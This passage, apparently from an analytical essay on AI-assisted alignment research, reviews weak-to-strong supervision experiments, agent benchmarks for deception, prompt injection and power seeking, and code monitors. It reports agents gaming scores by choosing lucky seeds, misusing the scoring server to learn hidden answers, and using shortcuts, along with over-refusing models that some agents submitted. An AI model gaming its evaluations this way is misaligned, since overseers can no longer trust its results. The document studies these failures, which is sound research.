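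In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, METR's Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) made a best guess that Anthropic was right that the overall risk was low as of July 2026. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, rather than on safeguards or alignment training. But they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and they weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. Their review was fairly light. They relied only on the company's internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it redacted nothing.

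Their reason for agreeing that the risk is low matters more than the agreement. If the risk is low because the models can't yet do catastrophic damage, that reassurance will weaken as the models improve, and someone will have to replace it with evidence about alignment before it no longer holds.

### What AI could contribute

The simplest argument for AI collaborators is that they would add labour. Wen and colleagues say that human researchers are the bottleneck, because there are far more exciting directions than people to pursue them. On this view, agents would be useful even without research taste, because they would free up the people who have it.

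The severity of the shortage is hard to check, since researchers in most fields would say they have more ideas than time. But the blackmail study shows what researchers spend their time on when nobody can predict how training will generalise. The team tried eight sets of instructions for generating the honeypot transcripts, and a version with none. They also compared documents with chats, and small datasets with large ones. They say that trying many variants of the datasets was among the most important parts of the project. Testing every combination of eight instructions, two formats and three dataset sizes, with three repeats to average out chance, would take 144 training runs. Each run is a well-defined task of the kind that agents already do well, provided there are chips to run it on.

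AI already did much of the work in that study. Claude wrote the dilemmas, drafted the answers, and then rewrote each answer to fit the constitution more closely. The rewriting was the most important step in making the advice data. When the team left it out, the misbehaviour rate was 19% instead of about 1%. People designed the procedure and chose the constitution as its standard, but they could hardly have rewritten thousands of answers by hand as quickly.

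Agents could also leave a better record of what fails. Wen and colleagues point out that researchers usually publish the method that worked and omit the promising ones that didn't. An agent's logs contain every failed attempt. This would be especially useful for understanding generalisation, since a theory has to account for training whose effects stayed narrow as well as training whose effects generalised.

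Pachocki writes that OpenAI has no satisfactory theory of how intelligence generalises and is unlikely to develop one soon without help from more powerful AI. If he is right, alignment research needs AI that can contribute to the theory as well as help with today's experiments. This helps explain why OpenAI puts automated alignment research and preparation for recursive self-improvement ahead of mathematics research, even though Pachocki says it could make its models better at mathematics research by concentrating on it.

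His claim is a forecast by someone with unusual access to the most capable models, and outsiders can't easily test it. People have worked for years without finding a theory, which is some evidence for his claim but doesn't show that a more powerful AI would find one. A theory of generalisation is a better target for automation than most conceptual work because it would make testable predictions. If an agent proposes that training on advice generalises further than training on examples of action, anyone with enough compute can train a model each way and compare them. But nobody can check the most important prediction, about models stronger than any yet built, until those models exist.

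If developing the theory requires more powerful AI, developers also have to build that AI before they have the theory that would predict its behavior. OpenAI admitted in 2022 that any model able to help might already be too dangerous to use. The METR review makes this problem more concrete, because limited capability now keeps the risk low, and developers would have to give that up to get the help.

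### Is labour what is missing?

Even if alignment research is too slow, adding human or AI researchers helps only if a shortage of researchers is slowing it down. The field may instead lack good metrics and ideas. Wen and colleagues themselves emphasize designing evaluations, which suggests that it does.

The blackmail study gives this objection considerable support. An agent told only to lower the honeypot rate could have trained on honeypot-like cases, reached 1% and reported success. More agents would have reached 1% faster. People knew something was wrong only because they had another measure. Großmann collects evidence that the danger of being misled by a measure grows with effort. In a 2023 experiment he cites, by Gao and colleagues, optimising harder against an imperfect measure at first improved performance by the true standard and then made it worse. Using agents adds other ways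 to be misled, but this one would exist even if every agent were honest and careful.

A good idea also greatly reduced the amount of data the team needed. By moving the dilemma from the assistant to the user, the team matched its earlier result with about one twenty-eighth as many tokens. But the idea came after much trial and error, so labour and ideas are not entirely separate. Agents might also help with measures, for example by searching for cases where two tests of the same property disagree. The labour argument seems right about running experiments but much weaker about deciding which experiments count. A laboratory that added a thousand agents but no new held-out tests would probably learn less than it expected.

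Alternatively, the field may need more time, because some problems appear only as models change. Anthropic's safety training for the Claude 4 models consisted almost entirely of chats, which had been enough while people mostly used models for chatting. The company found that this was no longer enough when it tested models that could act by themselves. Extra researchers could have looked for such a problem earlier, but they couldn't have measured the behaviour of models that didn't exist yet. Longer intervals between generations would let researchers study one model properly before its successor replaced it.

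Haste also affects what researchers choose to study. Anthropic's interpretability team, which examines the inside of neural networks, originally aimed to understand their mechanisms fully. Lindsey reports that over the past year it has turned towards work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, although it still does basic research on generalisation. He explains that the team has had to investigate real incidents, and that newer models such as Claude Mythos 5.2 can solve harder problems without writing down their reasoning, so people learn less by reading the models' written reasoning. Google DeepMind's interpretability team had made a similar move by late 2025, which *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Smith et al., 2025) describes as a pivot from ambitious reverse-engineering to more practical problems. These decisions are sensible for teams under pressure,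 but they mean that some of the people best placed to work towards a theory are spending less time on it.

A slower pace would ease that pressure, as would agents that took over some of the investigations. Pachocki wants both faster alignment work and slower scaling. Each makes the other more useful, because extra labour lets researchers run more experiments in the time they gain, and slower scaling gives them longer to study a model before it becomes obsolete.

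Großmann objects more fundamentally that alignment is not a problem research can solve once and for all. He argues first that there is no single target, because people's values differ, conflict and change, and AI systems may change the values by which people later judge them. Even with a fixed target, he argues, nobody can guarantee in general that a system meets it. For common kinds of neural network, checking an alignment property over every possible input is NP-hard, which means that no known method can do it efficiently in all cases. For systems powerful enough to carry out any computation, the question is undecidable, so no procedure can answer it correctly every time. A finite number of tests also cannot establish how a system will behave across an unlimited range of inputs. Finally, he argues that individually well-aligned systems could still do harm together, through competition or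 feedback between AI, people and institutions.

The mathematical part of this argument proves less than the paper's title suggests, because the results concern the worst case. Großmann accepts that people can solve narrow, well-specified alignment problems under restricted conditions. Programmers have long known that no procedure can verify every program, but they still verify particular programs by writing them in ways that make checking possible. Anthropic's risk report argues only that the risk is low, which is a weaker claim than a proof of alignment. The objection is stronger against the hope that an automated researcher will one day deliver a finished solution that makes it safe to continue development at full speed.

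Großmann regards safety as a continuing challenge, in which people have to keep adapting as AI systems, institutions and the interactions between them change. He doesn't offer this as an argument against using AI in alignment research, and it would be a poor one. Continuing work would probably require more testing and monitoring than a single solution would. AI agents could do a good share of that, but they could not settle whose values a system should follow. Großmann discusses a proposal to align AI with principles that come out of a fair process, instead of with any fixed set of values. He finds this more plausible than assuming that one set of values is correct, but people would then have to agree on what makes a process fair.

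## Can AI agents make progress on an open alignment problem?

In spring 2026, Wen and colleagues gave nine copies of Claude an unsolved alignment problem and a server that scored their attempts. A score of 1 would mean complete success. Two of the researchers had already spent a week on the problem and reached 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five more days.

The problem was weak-to-strong supervision, which means training a stronger model using only the judgements of a weaker one. Researchers study it because people may one day have to supervise models more capable than themselves.

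### A small model in place of people

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues posed the problem in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), part of OpenAI's Superalignment project. Reinforcement learning from human feedback works when raters can tell good behaviour from bad. If a future model writes a million lines of complicated code, no rater will be able to tell whether the code does what the user asked or is safe to run. Researchers can't yet study people supervising such a model because it doesn't exist, so the OpenAI team had a small model supervise a larger one, with the small model standing in for people and the larger one for the superhuman AI. The researchers know the right answers to the test questions, so they can check what the larger model has learned from its unreliable supervisor.

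The student copies some of the teacher's mistakes. But a large model has already learned a great deal from pretraining and may well be able to tell a good answer from a bad one, in which case the teacher only has to show it which distinction people care about. Burns and colleagues found some support for this. When a model at the level of GPT-2 supervised GPT-4 on standard language tasks, GPT-4 typically closed about half of the gap between the teacher's performance and its own best. It closed nearly 80% of the gap when the training also rewarded it for confidence in its own answers, including those that contradicted the teacher.

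The results were much worse on the task closest to real alignment work, predicting which of two chatbot responses people would prefer. The student usually recovered only about 10% of the gap on this task. OpenAI's *Weak-to-strong generalization* (2023), a summary of the paper, reports that the confidence method did not work on this data.

Burns and colleagues also note that their experiment may be easier than the real problem in two ways. First, future models will probably be very good at predicting what people would say, so they could easily learn to reproduce human errors, whereas GPT-4 had no particular practice at imitating small models. Second, GPT-4 had read plenty of human-level work on tasks like the ones in the tests. A superhuman model would have no superhuman examples to read, so its knowledge might be harder to bring out. A method that works when one language model supervises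 another could therefore fail when people supervise a superhuman AI.

### How the score works

The score is called performance gap recovered, or PGR. It uses three accuracies on the same test: the weak teacher's, the strong model's after training with the method, and the ceiling, which is the strong model's accuracy after training on the correct answers.

PGR = (method − weak teacher) / (ceiling − weak teacher)

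Suppose the teacher picks the better response 60% of the time and the ceiling is 80%, a gap of 20 percentage points. A PGR of 0.23 means that the student reaches 64.6%, and a PGR of 0.97 means 79.4%. A student that only matches its teacher scores 0, and one that does worse scores below 0. Because the formula divides by the gap, small differences in accuracy can look large. In this example, one extra percentage point of accuracy adds 0.05 to the PGR.

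### Nine agents and a scoring server

Wen and colleagues used two small open models from the Qwen family, a teacher with about half a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) and a student with about four billion. They chose this pair partly because each training run took less than two hours. The main task was again to pick the better of two chat responses. The test included examples from the same collections as the training data and from different ones.

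For the human attempt, two of the authors spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers. One method trained the student on all of the teacher's judgements, and another trained it only on those the teacher was confident about. The third drew answers out of the student without using the teacher, and the fourth trained the student to write critiques that would help the teacher judge. The best result was 0.23.

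The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.6, an older model than the one that failed at open-ended research in the shadow evaluations by Kirgis and colleagues. Each worked in its own sandbox, an isolated computing environment from which the researchers had removed the correct answers. The agents could post findings to a shared forum, exchange code, and send predictions to a remote server that returned a PGR. They also had the code for the human baselines, but no instructions on how to organise their work. Together they worked for 800 hours, or about 89 each, and cost roughly $18,000 in computing and model use.

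The agents did outperform the human researchers, as Wen and colleagues conclude, but the human attempt was modest. Two people worked eight hours a day for seven days, which comes to 112 hours, about a seventh of the agents' total. They tuned existing methods, while the agents could invent new ones and start from what the humans had built. The literature also contains many more methods than the four the humans tuned. For example, *Allspark* (2026) describes several that leave the strong model unchanged and use a weak model to guide its answers.

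One of the agents' simpler discoveries suggests that people could have beaten the human score. It trains the student on the half of the examples that the teacher is most confident about, then continues on all of them at half the learning rate, so that the noisier examples change the student less. This alone scored 0.68, and a person might well have thought of it with another week. The experiment is therefore better evidence that agents can search quickly and cheaply than that they can find things people can't.

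### One of the discoveries, step by step

The best method that Wen and colleagues describe in detail scored 0.93. It relies on a check that can be done without knowing the correct answers. A model that really prefers one response to another should still prefer it when their order is swapped.

The method first looks for such a preference inside the student. It shows the student every pair of responses in both orders and trains a probe, a simple classifier that reads the network's internal activity, to give opposite answers when the order is reversed. It tries this at each layer of the network and keeps the layer where the probe works best. Because the probe is trained without labels, it can sort the pairs into two groups but can't identify which group means "the first response is better". The method therefore picks the interpretation that agrees with the teacher on most examples. Even a teacher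 that is right only 60% of the time is usually good enough for this.

Next, the method compares the probe with the teacher on each example. It gives the example a high training weight if they agree and a very low one if they disagree, since a disagreement means at least one of them is wrong. The student then trains once on the reweighted data.

The method then improves the student using 200 unlabelled training examples. It makes a small random change to some of the student's parameters, tries the opposite change as well, and moves towards whichever makes the student's answers more consistent and more confident. Each answer's score is its consistency multiplied by its confidence. A student that gives one response an 80% chance of being better, whether that response is shown first or second, is perfectly consistent, and its answer scores 0.6. A student that gives 80% to whichever response comes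 first scores only 0.24. One that always answers 50% is consistent but has no confidence, so it scores 0.

Finally, the method repeats all of this from 16 random starting points and combines the predictions, leaving out the most extreme ones.

Most of these parts are familiar. Burns and colleagues suggested in 2023 looking for students that can disagree with their teacher and whose answers are consistent. The agents worked out how to combine the parts to score well, which is a large part of what machine learning researchers do. Wen and colleagues found most of the agents' ideas simple and intuitive, but a few "alien". One of those, which scored 0.75, selects training examples partly by whether the teacher gave the same label to other examples that the student represents similarly.

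Another weakness of the method is that an answer can be consistent and confident but wrong. A student that always preferred the longer response would do very well on the label-free check. In this experiment, the student's strongest preference evidently matched what people wanted most of the time. The weakness matters for the method's intended use because, in a superhuman model, "what a human rater would say" might be just as consistent a preference as "what is actually better", and the human teacher's labels would favour the first. Burns and colleagues worried about this imitation problem.

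### Keeping the agents from having the same idea

The researchers gave each of the nine agents a different starting direction, such as using interpretability tools or changing how much weight each training example gets, so the agents were not entirely free to choose what to work on. The directions were short and deliberately vague. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 454*, quotes one in full: "combining weak-to-strong supervision and unsupervised elicitation".

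A second team of nine agents worked without directions and soon converged on a few approaches, mainly self-training, in which the student learns from its own predictions. According to Anthropic, they scored a little under 0.7, almost three times the human score. To track the convergence, Wen and colleagues had Claude sort every idea into one of eleven families and calculated the Shannon entropy, a measure of how evenly the agents were spread across the families. It is 0 bits when all nine agents work on the same family and about 3.2 bits when each works on a different one. Entropy fell quickly in the undirected team, but directions largely prevented this in the other team.

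This compares one team with one other, so luck may account for part of the difference. In *Fork-and-Flush*, Cai, Ziakas and colleagues (2026) ran eight identical agents on the same programming problem, and the agents' final scores ranged from 68 to 100. Each agent tended to settle into one kind of solution, which the researchers call an idea basin, and kept refining it even when other agents had found something much better.

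The narrowing itself seems to be real, because other researchers have found it in different settings. In *Beneath the Diff*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2026) let agents modify machine learning code for 500 rounds on four tasks. The edits looked as varied at the end as at the beginning, but the agents were attempting 50 to 70% fewer kinds of change. They kept returning to whatever reliably raised their score. By round 300, gains on that score were 2.0 to 2.6 times as large as those on independent tests. *AI for Auto-Research* (2026), a survey of the field, cites evidence that ideas from language models cluster in narrow regions, and warns that adding more agents may not solve this.

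One way to counteract agents getting stuck is to restart them without their earlier conversation. Cai and colleagues periodically replaced an agent with four fresh copies, which kept its files but not its conversation, and continued with whichever copy did best. Across 13 tasks, this gave an average score of 0.78 on a common scale, compared with 0.54 for the best of four separate agents on the same total budget. On the 11 tasks where they tested the parts separately, clearing the conversation and branching into copies each helped, but much less than doing both. This suggests that an agent's earlier reasoning helps to keep it stuck.

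He et al. steered their agents towards neglected kinds of change, blocked ideas too similar to recent ones, and undid changes when gains on a second test lagged too far behind those on the first. The share of the improvement that carried over to a test no part of the system had used rose by 84%.

More diversity doesn't always help, however. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), a follow-up on failures that public benchmarks already measure, found that broader exploration was not associated with higher scores and that assigning agents different directions brought no benefit. This may be because the standard methods for those failures already work fairly well, so there is less to gain from trying others. In weak-to-strong supervision, by contrast, the approach the agents favoured when left alone was much worse than the best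 one available.

Wen and colleagues also learned not to direct the agents too closely. Agents given a fixed sequence of steps, from proposing an idea through planning and coding to a full experiment, did worse than agents given none, because they started compute-heavy training before checking the assumption behind an idea. Agents without the sequence ran a small test first and dropped the idea if the assumption was false. A list of specific ideas that Claude had written beforehand also worked badly, since it was weighted heavily towards self-training and many of its plausible ideas turned out to be useless. These lessons come from development runs, which the team did not repeat at full scale.

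### Shortcuts and lucky seeds

The agents also found ways to raise the score without solving the problem. When the task was to judge whether answers to mathematics questions were correct, one agent noticed that the most common answer to each question was usually right. It had the student choose that answer and ignored the teacher. On coding questions, agents worked out which solutions came from the same language model and which models tended to be right. Some ran the code to see whether it worked.

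Running code to find out whether it works defeats the purpose of this experiment, which is about situations where the supervisor has no such check, though it is sensible in ordinary programming. The researchers had already tried to remove patterns like these from the data. They used only the chat task for the main search because it was the hardest to exploit.

Other tricks worked on any of the tasks. Training a model involves random choices, set by a number called a seed, so the same method does slightly better with some seeds than with others. Agents tried many seeds, kept the best model and used it to train the next one. If chance typically moves a method's PGR by about 0.05 in either direction, the best of 20 runs will score about 0.09 above the method's true average. Agents also misused the scoring server to learn some of the hidden test answers.

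Wen and colleagues had predicted none of these tricks, and when they blocked some, the agents found others. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was about ten in hundreds of hours of work, which is too few to be practical. *PostTrainBench* (2026) reports similar behaviour from other agents that train models. All of them showed they knew the rules about test data, but one, GPT-5.1 Codex Max, still gamed a benchmark with three of the four models it was training.

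Anthropic says it detected and disqualified the entries that cheated, but the 0.97 is probably still a little too high. The agents could submit as often as they liked, so they chose methods using the same test that produced the final score, and the highest of many noisy scores tends to be a lucky one. Chen and colleagues make this point about their own best result, which they picked from roughly 150. Such luck could explain a few hundredths, or perhaps a tenth, but not a rise from 0.23 to 0.97.

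### Trying the methods elsewhere

Wen and colleagues put two of the agents' best methods through a stricter test on the mathematics and coding tasks, which had played no part in the search for these methods. They could adjust settings such as the learning rate, but could not add or remove any part of a method.

The top idea scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding. The coding score was about twice the best human-tuned result. In the example with a teacher at 60% and a ceiling at 80%, 0.47 would mean an accuracy of 69.4%. The other idea scored 0.75 on mathematics but made the student worse on coding. It depended heavily on the student's answers before any training, which were much weaker for code.

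Testing on a new subject mattered because the shortcuts found in mathematics and coding also worked on the less familiar test questions included with each task, such as harder problems or problems from another source. For example, if the most common answer is usually right for ordinary competition problems, it may be right for harder ones too. That rule doesn't help judge which of two chat responses is kinder or clearer, so a method that depends on it would fail there.

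The top idea also worked on mathematics and coding, which is good evidence that it does not just exploit one dataset. But the teacher and student were the same two small models throughout, and every task was a choice between two options. Anthropic therefore tried one idea on Claude Sonnet 4, a much larger model, using the company's own training systems and data about which responses people found helpful. The score rose by 0.5 points, which could be due to chance.

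The method tried on Sonnet 4 had scored 0.78, well below the best, according to the more detailed account by Wen and colleagues, although Anthropic describes it as the agents' most effective. It estimates how likely the teacher is to be wrong about each example and corrects the labels using the student's own preferences. When Sonnet 4 had to answer with a single letter, A or B, its preferences were too weak to correct much. The team suspects that letting the model reason before answering would have helped, but did not try it. The trial is therefore weak evidence about the top method, which nobody has reported testing on a large model, and The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* reads too much into it by reporting that the results vanished in production. Still, the experiment has not produced an example of an agent's discovery improving a model that people use.

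### When many quick attempts are enough

Anthropic suggests that a large number of ideas might make up for a lack of research taste. Agents that can run many cheap experiments may eventually find what an experienced researcher would have guessed, and also things the researcher would have dismissed. The experiment partly supports this. Wen and colleagues say that agents succeeded in many directions the researchers had expected to fail, and that checking the agents' solutions took the researchers far less time than inventing their own would have.

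This was possible because training runs took under two hours and the agents could see from a score almost immediately whether an idea had worked. If each experiment had needed two weeks of training, the team of nine would not have finished a single one in five days. They would have gone wrong just as quickly if the score had been a poor measure of progress. The agents in the shadow evaluations had no such score.

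People had arranged both conditions. Besides choosing a problem with a clear score, they picked two models with a large gap between them, removed patterns from the data, watched for cheating and decided which methods to test elsewhere. Clark thinks people's only meaningful part was setting the research directions, and that the real question is when AI will be able to do that too. This seems to me to understate what people did, or at least to emphasize the wrong part of it. The agents without directions also beat the human score, but they could not have done so if someone had not already found a way to score progress on the problem.

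Anthropic hopes the results will help with problems that have no such numerical score. If agents found a weak-to-strong method that worked across many subjects, developers could use it to train agents to judge fuzzier questions, such as whether a research project is well planned. The agents would learn from people's imperfect judgements and, with luck, become better judges than those people.

It would be hard to tell whether a method had worked on tasks that people cannot judge reliably. Calculating a PGR requires the ceiling, which comes from training on correct answers. Wen and colleagues had correct answers for chat responses, mathematics and code, but nobody has them for these tasks. No server could return a score, so developers would have to decide whether to trust the method from its record on problems whose answers they already knew.

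## Can AI agents fix alignment failures that can already be measured?

Several common alignment failures already have public benchmarks, so agents can use the scores to guide their work. Chen and colleagues asked agents running on Claude Opus 4.8, the model that did badly at open-ended research in the shadow evaluations, to work on ten such failures. The agents had to find ways to train small open models, with two to seven billion parameters, to misbehave less.

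The table shows how far the agents got on each failure, using figures from the version of the study that Anthropic published in August 2026. "Gap closed" is how far their best method moved the model from its original score towards a perfect one.

| Failure | What the model does wrong | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploits a proxy for the goal instead of doing what the user wants | 96% |
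| Deception | States something it knows to be false when under pressure | 82% |
| Prompt injection | Obeys an instruction hidden in a document or a tool's output | 79% |
| Jailbreaks | Helps with a harmful request that someone has disguised | 67% |
| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group shape what it writes | 60% |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information where it should not | 57% |
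| Power seeking | Takes harmful or covert actions to gain an advantage | 41% |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that a given source does not support | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it does not know | 39% |
| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's mistaken belief | 26% |

The team matched each failure with a model that had plenty of room to improve. It excluded any pairing in which the model scored above 0.9 out of 1 on one of the benchmarks, or below 0.05, because a score that low might mean the model lacked the ability to do the task. The results therefore describe small models with obvious problems, and a carefully trained commercial model would have less to fix.

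### Deception, from survey to leaderboard

The agents worked on deception in Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model. Gemma would answer a factual question correctly, then contradict that answer when a user offered it a tip or asked it to continue a passage containing a false statement. The agents used the MASK benchmark, which compares a model's answers under pressure with its answers to neutral questions to distinguish lying from ignorance.

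Before the research agents proposed any methods, four other agents searched the literature and wrote a shared survey. It covered general safety training, methods aimed at deception, the causes of deception and the weaknesses of the usual tests for it, and recent work in neighbouring areas. Each entry described a method and the settings another agent would need to reproduce it. The five research agents then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Their briefing listed the benchmarks and Gemma's current scores but included no test questions.

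For each attempt, an agent ranked a few candidate methods and wrote a short paper on its first choice before training anything. The paper had to explain why the failure arises, cite at least five earlier works, and describe the training objective, data and settings. The system then froze the text and later posted it beside the result, so nobody could adjust the rationale to fit the outcome. Researchers in medicine and psychology preregister their studies for the same reason. Even with preregistration, a method can still come out best by chance.

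Next, a monitor also running on Opus 4.8 read the code and rejected any method that used benchmark data or took training examples from Claude or another larger model. Without the ban on larger models' examples, Claude could have written thousands of honest answers for Gemma to imitate, and the experiment would mostly have shown that a small model can copy a better-behaved one. Another monitor compared the paper with the code and rejected the method if they differed in any important way.

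An approved method got about 30 minutes of training on one H200, a high-end AI chip. The agent then sent the trained model to a separate evaluator, which returned the scores. The method went onto a leaderboard and a forum where other agents could read it and extend its code. Each new attempt began in a fresh session with only a memory file of earlier attempts, which may have helped the agents avoid getting stuck in the way Cai and colleagues found in long conversations.

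The best of the 163 methods in this run asks Gemma neutral questions, keeps its answers, and then trains it to give the same answers under pressure. That alone might teach Gemma to contradict whatever a user adds to a question, so the method includes pairs of prompts that differ only in whether a planted statement is true. For example, Gemma learns to correct a passage that gives Sydney as the capital of Australia, but to continue without correcting it if the passage gives Canberra. Other examples teach Gemma to keep following harmless instructions about format. The full training set had between 2,000 and 2,600 examples, and Gemma had written nearly all the text it learned to produce.

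### How one neglected benchmark gives a score of zero

Each failure had three to five benchmarks for the agents to improve. For each benchmark, the evaluator calculated the share of the gap that the method had closed:

gap closed = (score after training − score before) / (1 − score before)

A model that rises from 0.5 to 0.8 closes 60% of the gap. This measure is much like the PGR in the weak-to-strong experiment by Wen and colleagues, except that its ceiling is a perfect score, which a small model may not be able to reach.

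The overall score is the geometric mean of these shares. For three benchmarks, that is the cube root of the three shares multiplied together. Suppose a method closes 60% of the gap on two benchmarks and leaves the third unchanged. Its ordinary average would be 40%, but its geometric mean is 0. If the method also closed 10% of the gap on the third benchmark, its score would be 33%. An agent therefore gains most by working on the benchmark where it has closed the smallest share of the gap.

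The rule helps explain the low figure for sycophancy. The winning method closed 68% of the gap on a test of feedback about users' work, and 33% on one based on an online forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. Its overall score was 26%, so it must have closed less than a tenth of the gap on the remaining test, which concerns factual answers.

Chen and colleagues also tested whether using several benchmarks made a difference. One team of agents worked on prompt injection with a single benchmark, and its best method closed 71% of the gap on that benchmark. On two other prompt injection benchmarks, the same method closed 2% of the gap on one and made the model worse on the other. Three more teams each worked on a different jailbreak benchmark. All three improved their own score, but their best methods made almost no difference, on average, to the benchmarks they hadn't seen. Anthropic's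 researchers had the same problem in the blackmail study, where training on cases like the test nearly solved the test but improved little else. Using several benchmarks avoided much of this problem, but people had to find and check those benchmarks first. Chen and colleagues read about 25 examples and 25 model responses by hand for every benchmark they considered.

### Tests the agents never saw

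Each failure also had a held-out benchmark, which had to test for the same kind of misbehaviour in a different setting. The method at the top of the leaderboard beat the original model on this benchmark for all ten failures. Some held-out benchmarks differed more from the training conditions than others. The one for prompt injection moved from text prompts to an agent using tools, while the one for power seeking used new games from a benchmark the agents had already worked on.

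The team then used the held-out scores to choose among the leading methods, so those scores were not a fully independent check of the chosen methods. The team therefore also used Petri, an automated auditing tool that grades each conversation from 1 (safest) to 10. The chosen methods improved the audit score for almost every failure, in conversations of one, three and five turns.

For some failures, the improvement was much smaller in audits than on benchmarks. In three-turn audits for deception, Gemma's average score fell from 7.5 to about 5.7, less than a third of the way to a perfect 1. The same method had closed 82% of the gap on the honesty benchmarks. For prompt injection, the average audit score fell from 8.7 to 2.1, more than four fifths of the way to 1. Audits are harsher than benchmark averages because the judge grades the worst moment in each conversation, but an auditor could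 still often push the improved model into deception.

Reaching the top of the leaderboard may also have improved the models' behaviour less than the benchmark scores suggested. For these two failures, Chen and colleagues audited methods from four places in the ranking. The middle-ranked deception method had an audit score of 5.4 and the winner 5.7 (lower is better), a difference well within the margin of error. For prompt injection, the middle-ranked method scored 2.5 and the winner 2.1. The benchmarks may have been unable to guide further improvement, or the small models may already have been close to the best behaviour they could manage. Behaviour may also keep improving as benchmark scores rise, but too slowly to detect with only four methods. At the bottom of the ranking, one deception method had a slightly positive benchmark score but an audit score of 8.1, worse than the original model's.

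The team also repeated the training on models 1.8 to 4.7 times the size of the originals, and the gains persisted on both the held-out benchmarks and the audits. This is a better result than Wen and colleagues got when they tried an agent's idea on Claude Sonnet 4, but it was a much easier test because the team's largest model had only about 14 billion parameters.

### What the fixes cost

A model can look safer by becoming less useful. To catch this, the evaluator also gave every trained model short tests of general knowledge, school mathematics and instruction-following, and disqualified methods that significantly damaged these abilities.

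This check could detect only large losses. Each test had 200 or 300 questions, so a method usually failed only if a score dropped by more than about 11 to 13 percentage points. Knowledge scores held steady or improved for eight of the ten winning methods, and mathematics scores did so for seven. The method for reward hacking lost ten points in mathematics. Instruction-following scores fell for all ten methods, and five of them, including those for deception and jailbreaks, lost between 9.5 and 12 points.

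Chance is a poor explanation for all ten losses, though it could explain any one of them. If training had no effect on instruction-following, ten losses out of ten would be about as likely as ten heads in a row, or roughly one in a thousand. The true probability is somewhat higher, because the tests used the same questions and several failures shared a starting model. It still seems likely that the training made instruction-following worse, and it makes sense that a model trained to resist some of what users write would also follow some legitimate instructions less well. Anthropic announced that the fixes came "without degrading capabilities", which is too strong. The later version of the paper says that the methods "largely" preserve capability.

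A larger experiment shows how tempting it is to give up usefulness to make a model safer. Twelve agents spent a week training a model with 32 billion parameters, and another twelve trained one with 72 billion. They tried to reduce ten kinds of harm at once, some of them also in the table, and used audits to score their progress. The average audit score fell from 6.2 to 4.9 for the smaller model and from 6.5 to 4.3 for the larger one. Reducing one kind of harm seldom made another much worse, and about a third of the submissions for the smaller model reduced all ten.

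The agents could have scored far higher by making the model refuse more requests. For the 32-billion-parameter model, the best accepted submission scored 21.6 out of 100, while the best rejected one scored 48. The rejected model was safer on nine of the ten kinds of harm, but it also refused more harmless requests. The evaluator rejected 73 submissions for this model, and 69 of them had this fault. The agents would probably have chosen such a model as their winner if the researchers hadn't foreseen the shortcut and added a check for it.

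### Thirty human ideas, one attempt each

Chen and colleagues also asked 28 human researchers to propose methods for the same benchmarks. The researchers had worked on technical AI safety for an average of two and a half years, and all had written a paper on at least one of the ten failures. They submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the failures. They had up to eight hours for each idea and could use AI to find papers and help with the writing, but the concept had to be their own. Chen's team then implemented each idea and trained the relevant model three times with different random seeds.

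The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures. The margin was fairly small for deception (82% against 68%) and much larger for jailbreaks (67% against 10%). All the human ideas for reward hacking and social bias scored zero.

The comparison heavily favours the agents, and the team says it should not be read as a direct contest. The human researchers never saw a score and couldn't revise their ideas, while the agents saw a score after every attempt, and their result is the best of roughly 150. The geometric mean increases this advantage, because an idea that does not improve one benchmark scores zero however well it does on the others. An agent can see which benchmark did not improve and try again.

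Anthropic's announcement compares the agents' average best result on deception over several runs, 85%, with 20% for the average human idea. Two of the six human ideas closed 68% and 51% of the gap, which accounts for nearly the whole average, so the other four must have achieved almost nothing. A fairer experiment would let people revise their ideas after seeing the scores, or compare their ideas with the agents' first attempts.

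The strongest argument for using agents is that their attempts are cheap. On deception, a team of five agents took 9.7 hours to beat the best human idea. Model use cost about $4 an hour for each agent, or roughly $200 in total, not counting the chips. The human researchers were paid $150 an hour, or up to $1,200 for one untested idea. People might well beat the agents if they had as many attempts, but few laboratories would pay for 150 human attempts.

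The two best methods for reducing deception also share a central idea, which is to train the model to give its own honest answers under pressure. The human version focuses on prompts where the model had given in, while the agents' version adds the matched pairs of true and false statements. On deception, at least, the agents seem to have won by refining this idea rather than finding a better one.

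Chen and colleagues then gave 30 new runs a human idea to start from and compared them with 30 runs in which the agents chose their own direction. The results were about the same. On jailbreaks, the team also gave each of the five agents a different human idea. This made the search more varied at first, but the extra variety disappeared after about 20 methods.

The agents still relied heavily on human ideas, which they drew from a survey of published research at the start of both groups of runs. For sycophancy, 98% of their methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, an approach published in 2023. In runs without internet access, removing the survey as well lowered the best sycophancy score from 29% to 21%, although repeated runs can differ by more than that. The experiment suggests only that an extra idea from an experienced researcher adds little when agents can already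 read the literature and test what they find.

The team could push the agents towards less familiar methods by accepting only proposals that an AI judge found surprising. The benchmark scores were as good as before or better, but they didn't predict how safe the new methods would be in the audits. There, the new method for power seeking was much safer than the ordinary one, but the new method for sycophancy was less safe.

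### Training an unfinished Claude

In the experiments so far, a strong model trained much weaker ones. To align their own successors, agents will have to work on models more capable than themselves. As an early test, Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 work on an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.8. This version had received some initial alignment training, but not most of what Anthropic gives a model before release. The two models were close in general ability, scoring 156 and 158 on an index compiled by Epoch AI.

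Sonnet 5 tried to reduce all ten failures at once, using audits to score its attempts. The team rejected any solution that made one failure significantly worse, led the model to refuse more harmless requests, or made it more likely to notice that someone was testing it. To limit the resources each attempt used, the team let Sonnet 5 create training data but not change the training method. A similar restriction had lowered scores with a small model. Agents working on sycophancy reached a best score of 6% when they could only train the model to imitate examples, compared with 26% when they could use any method.

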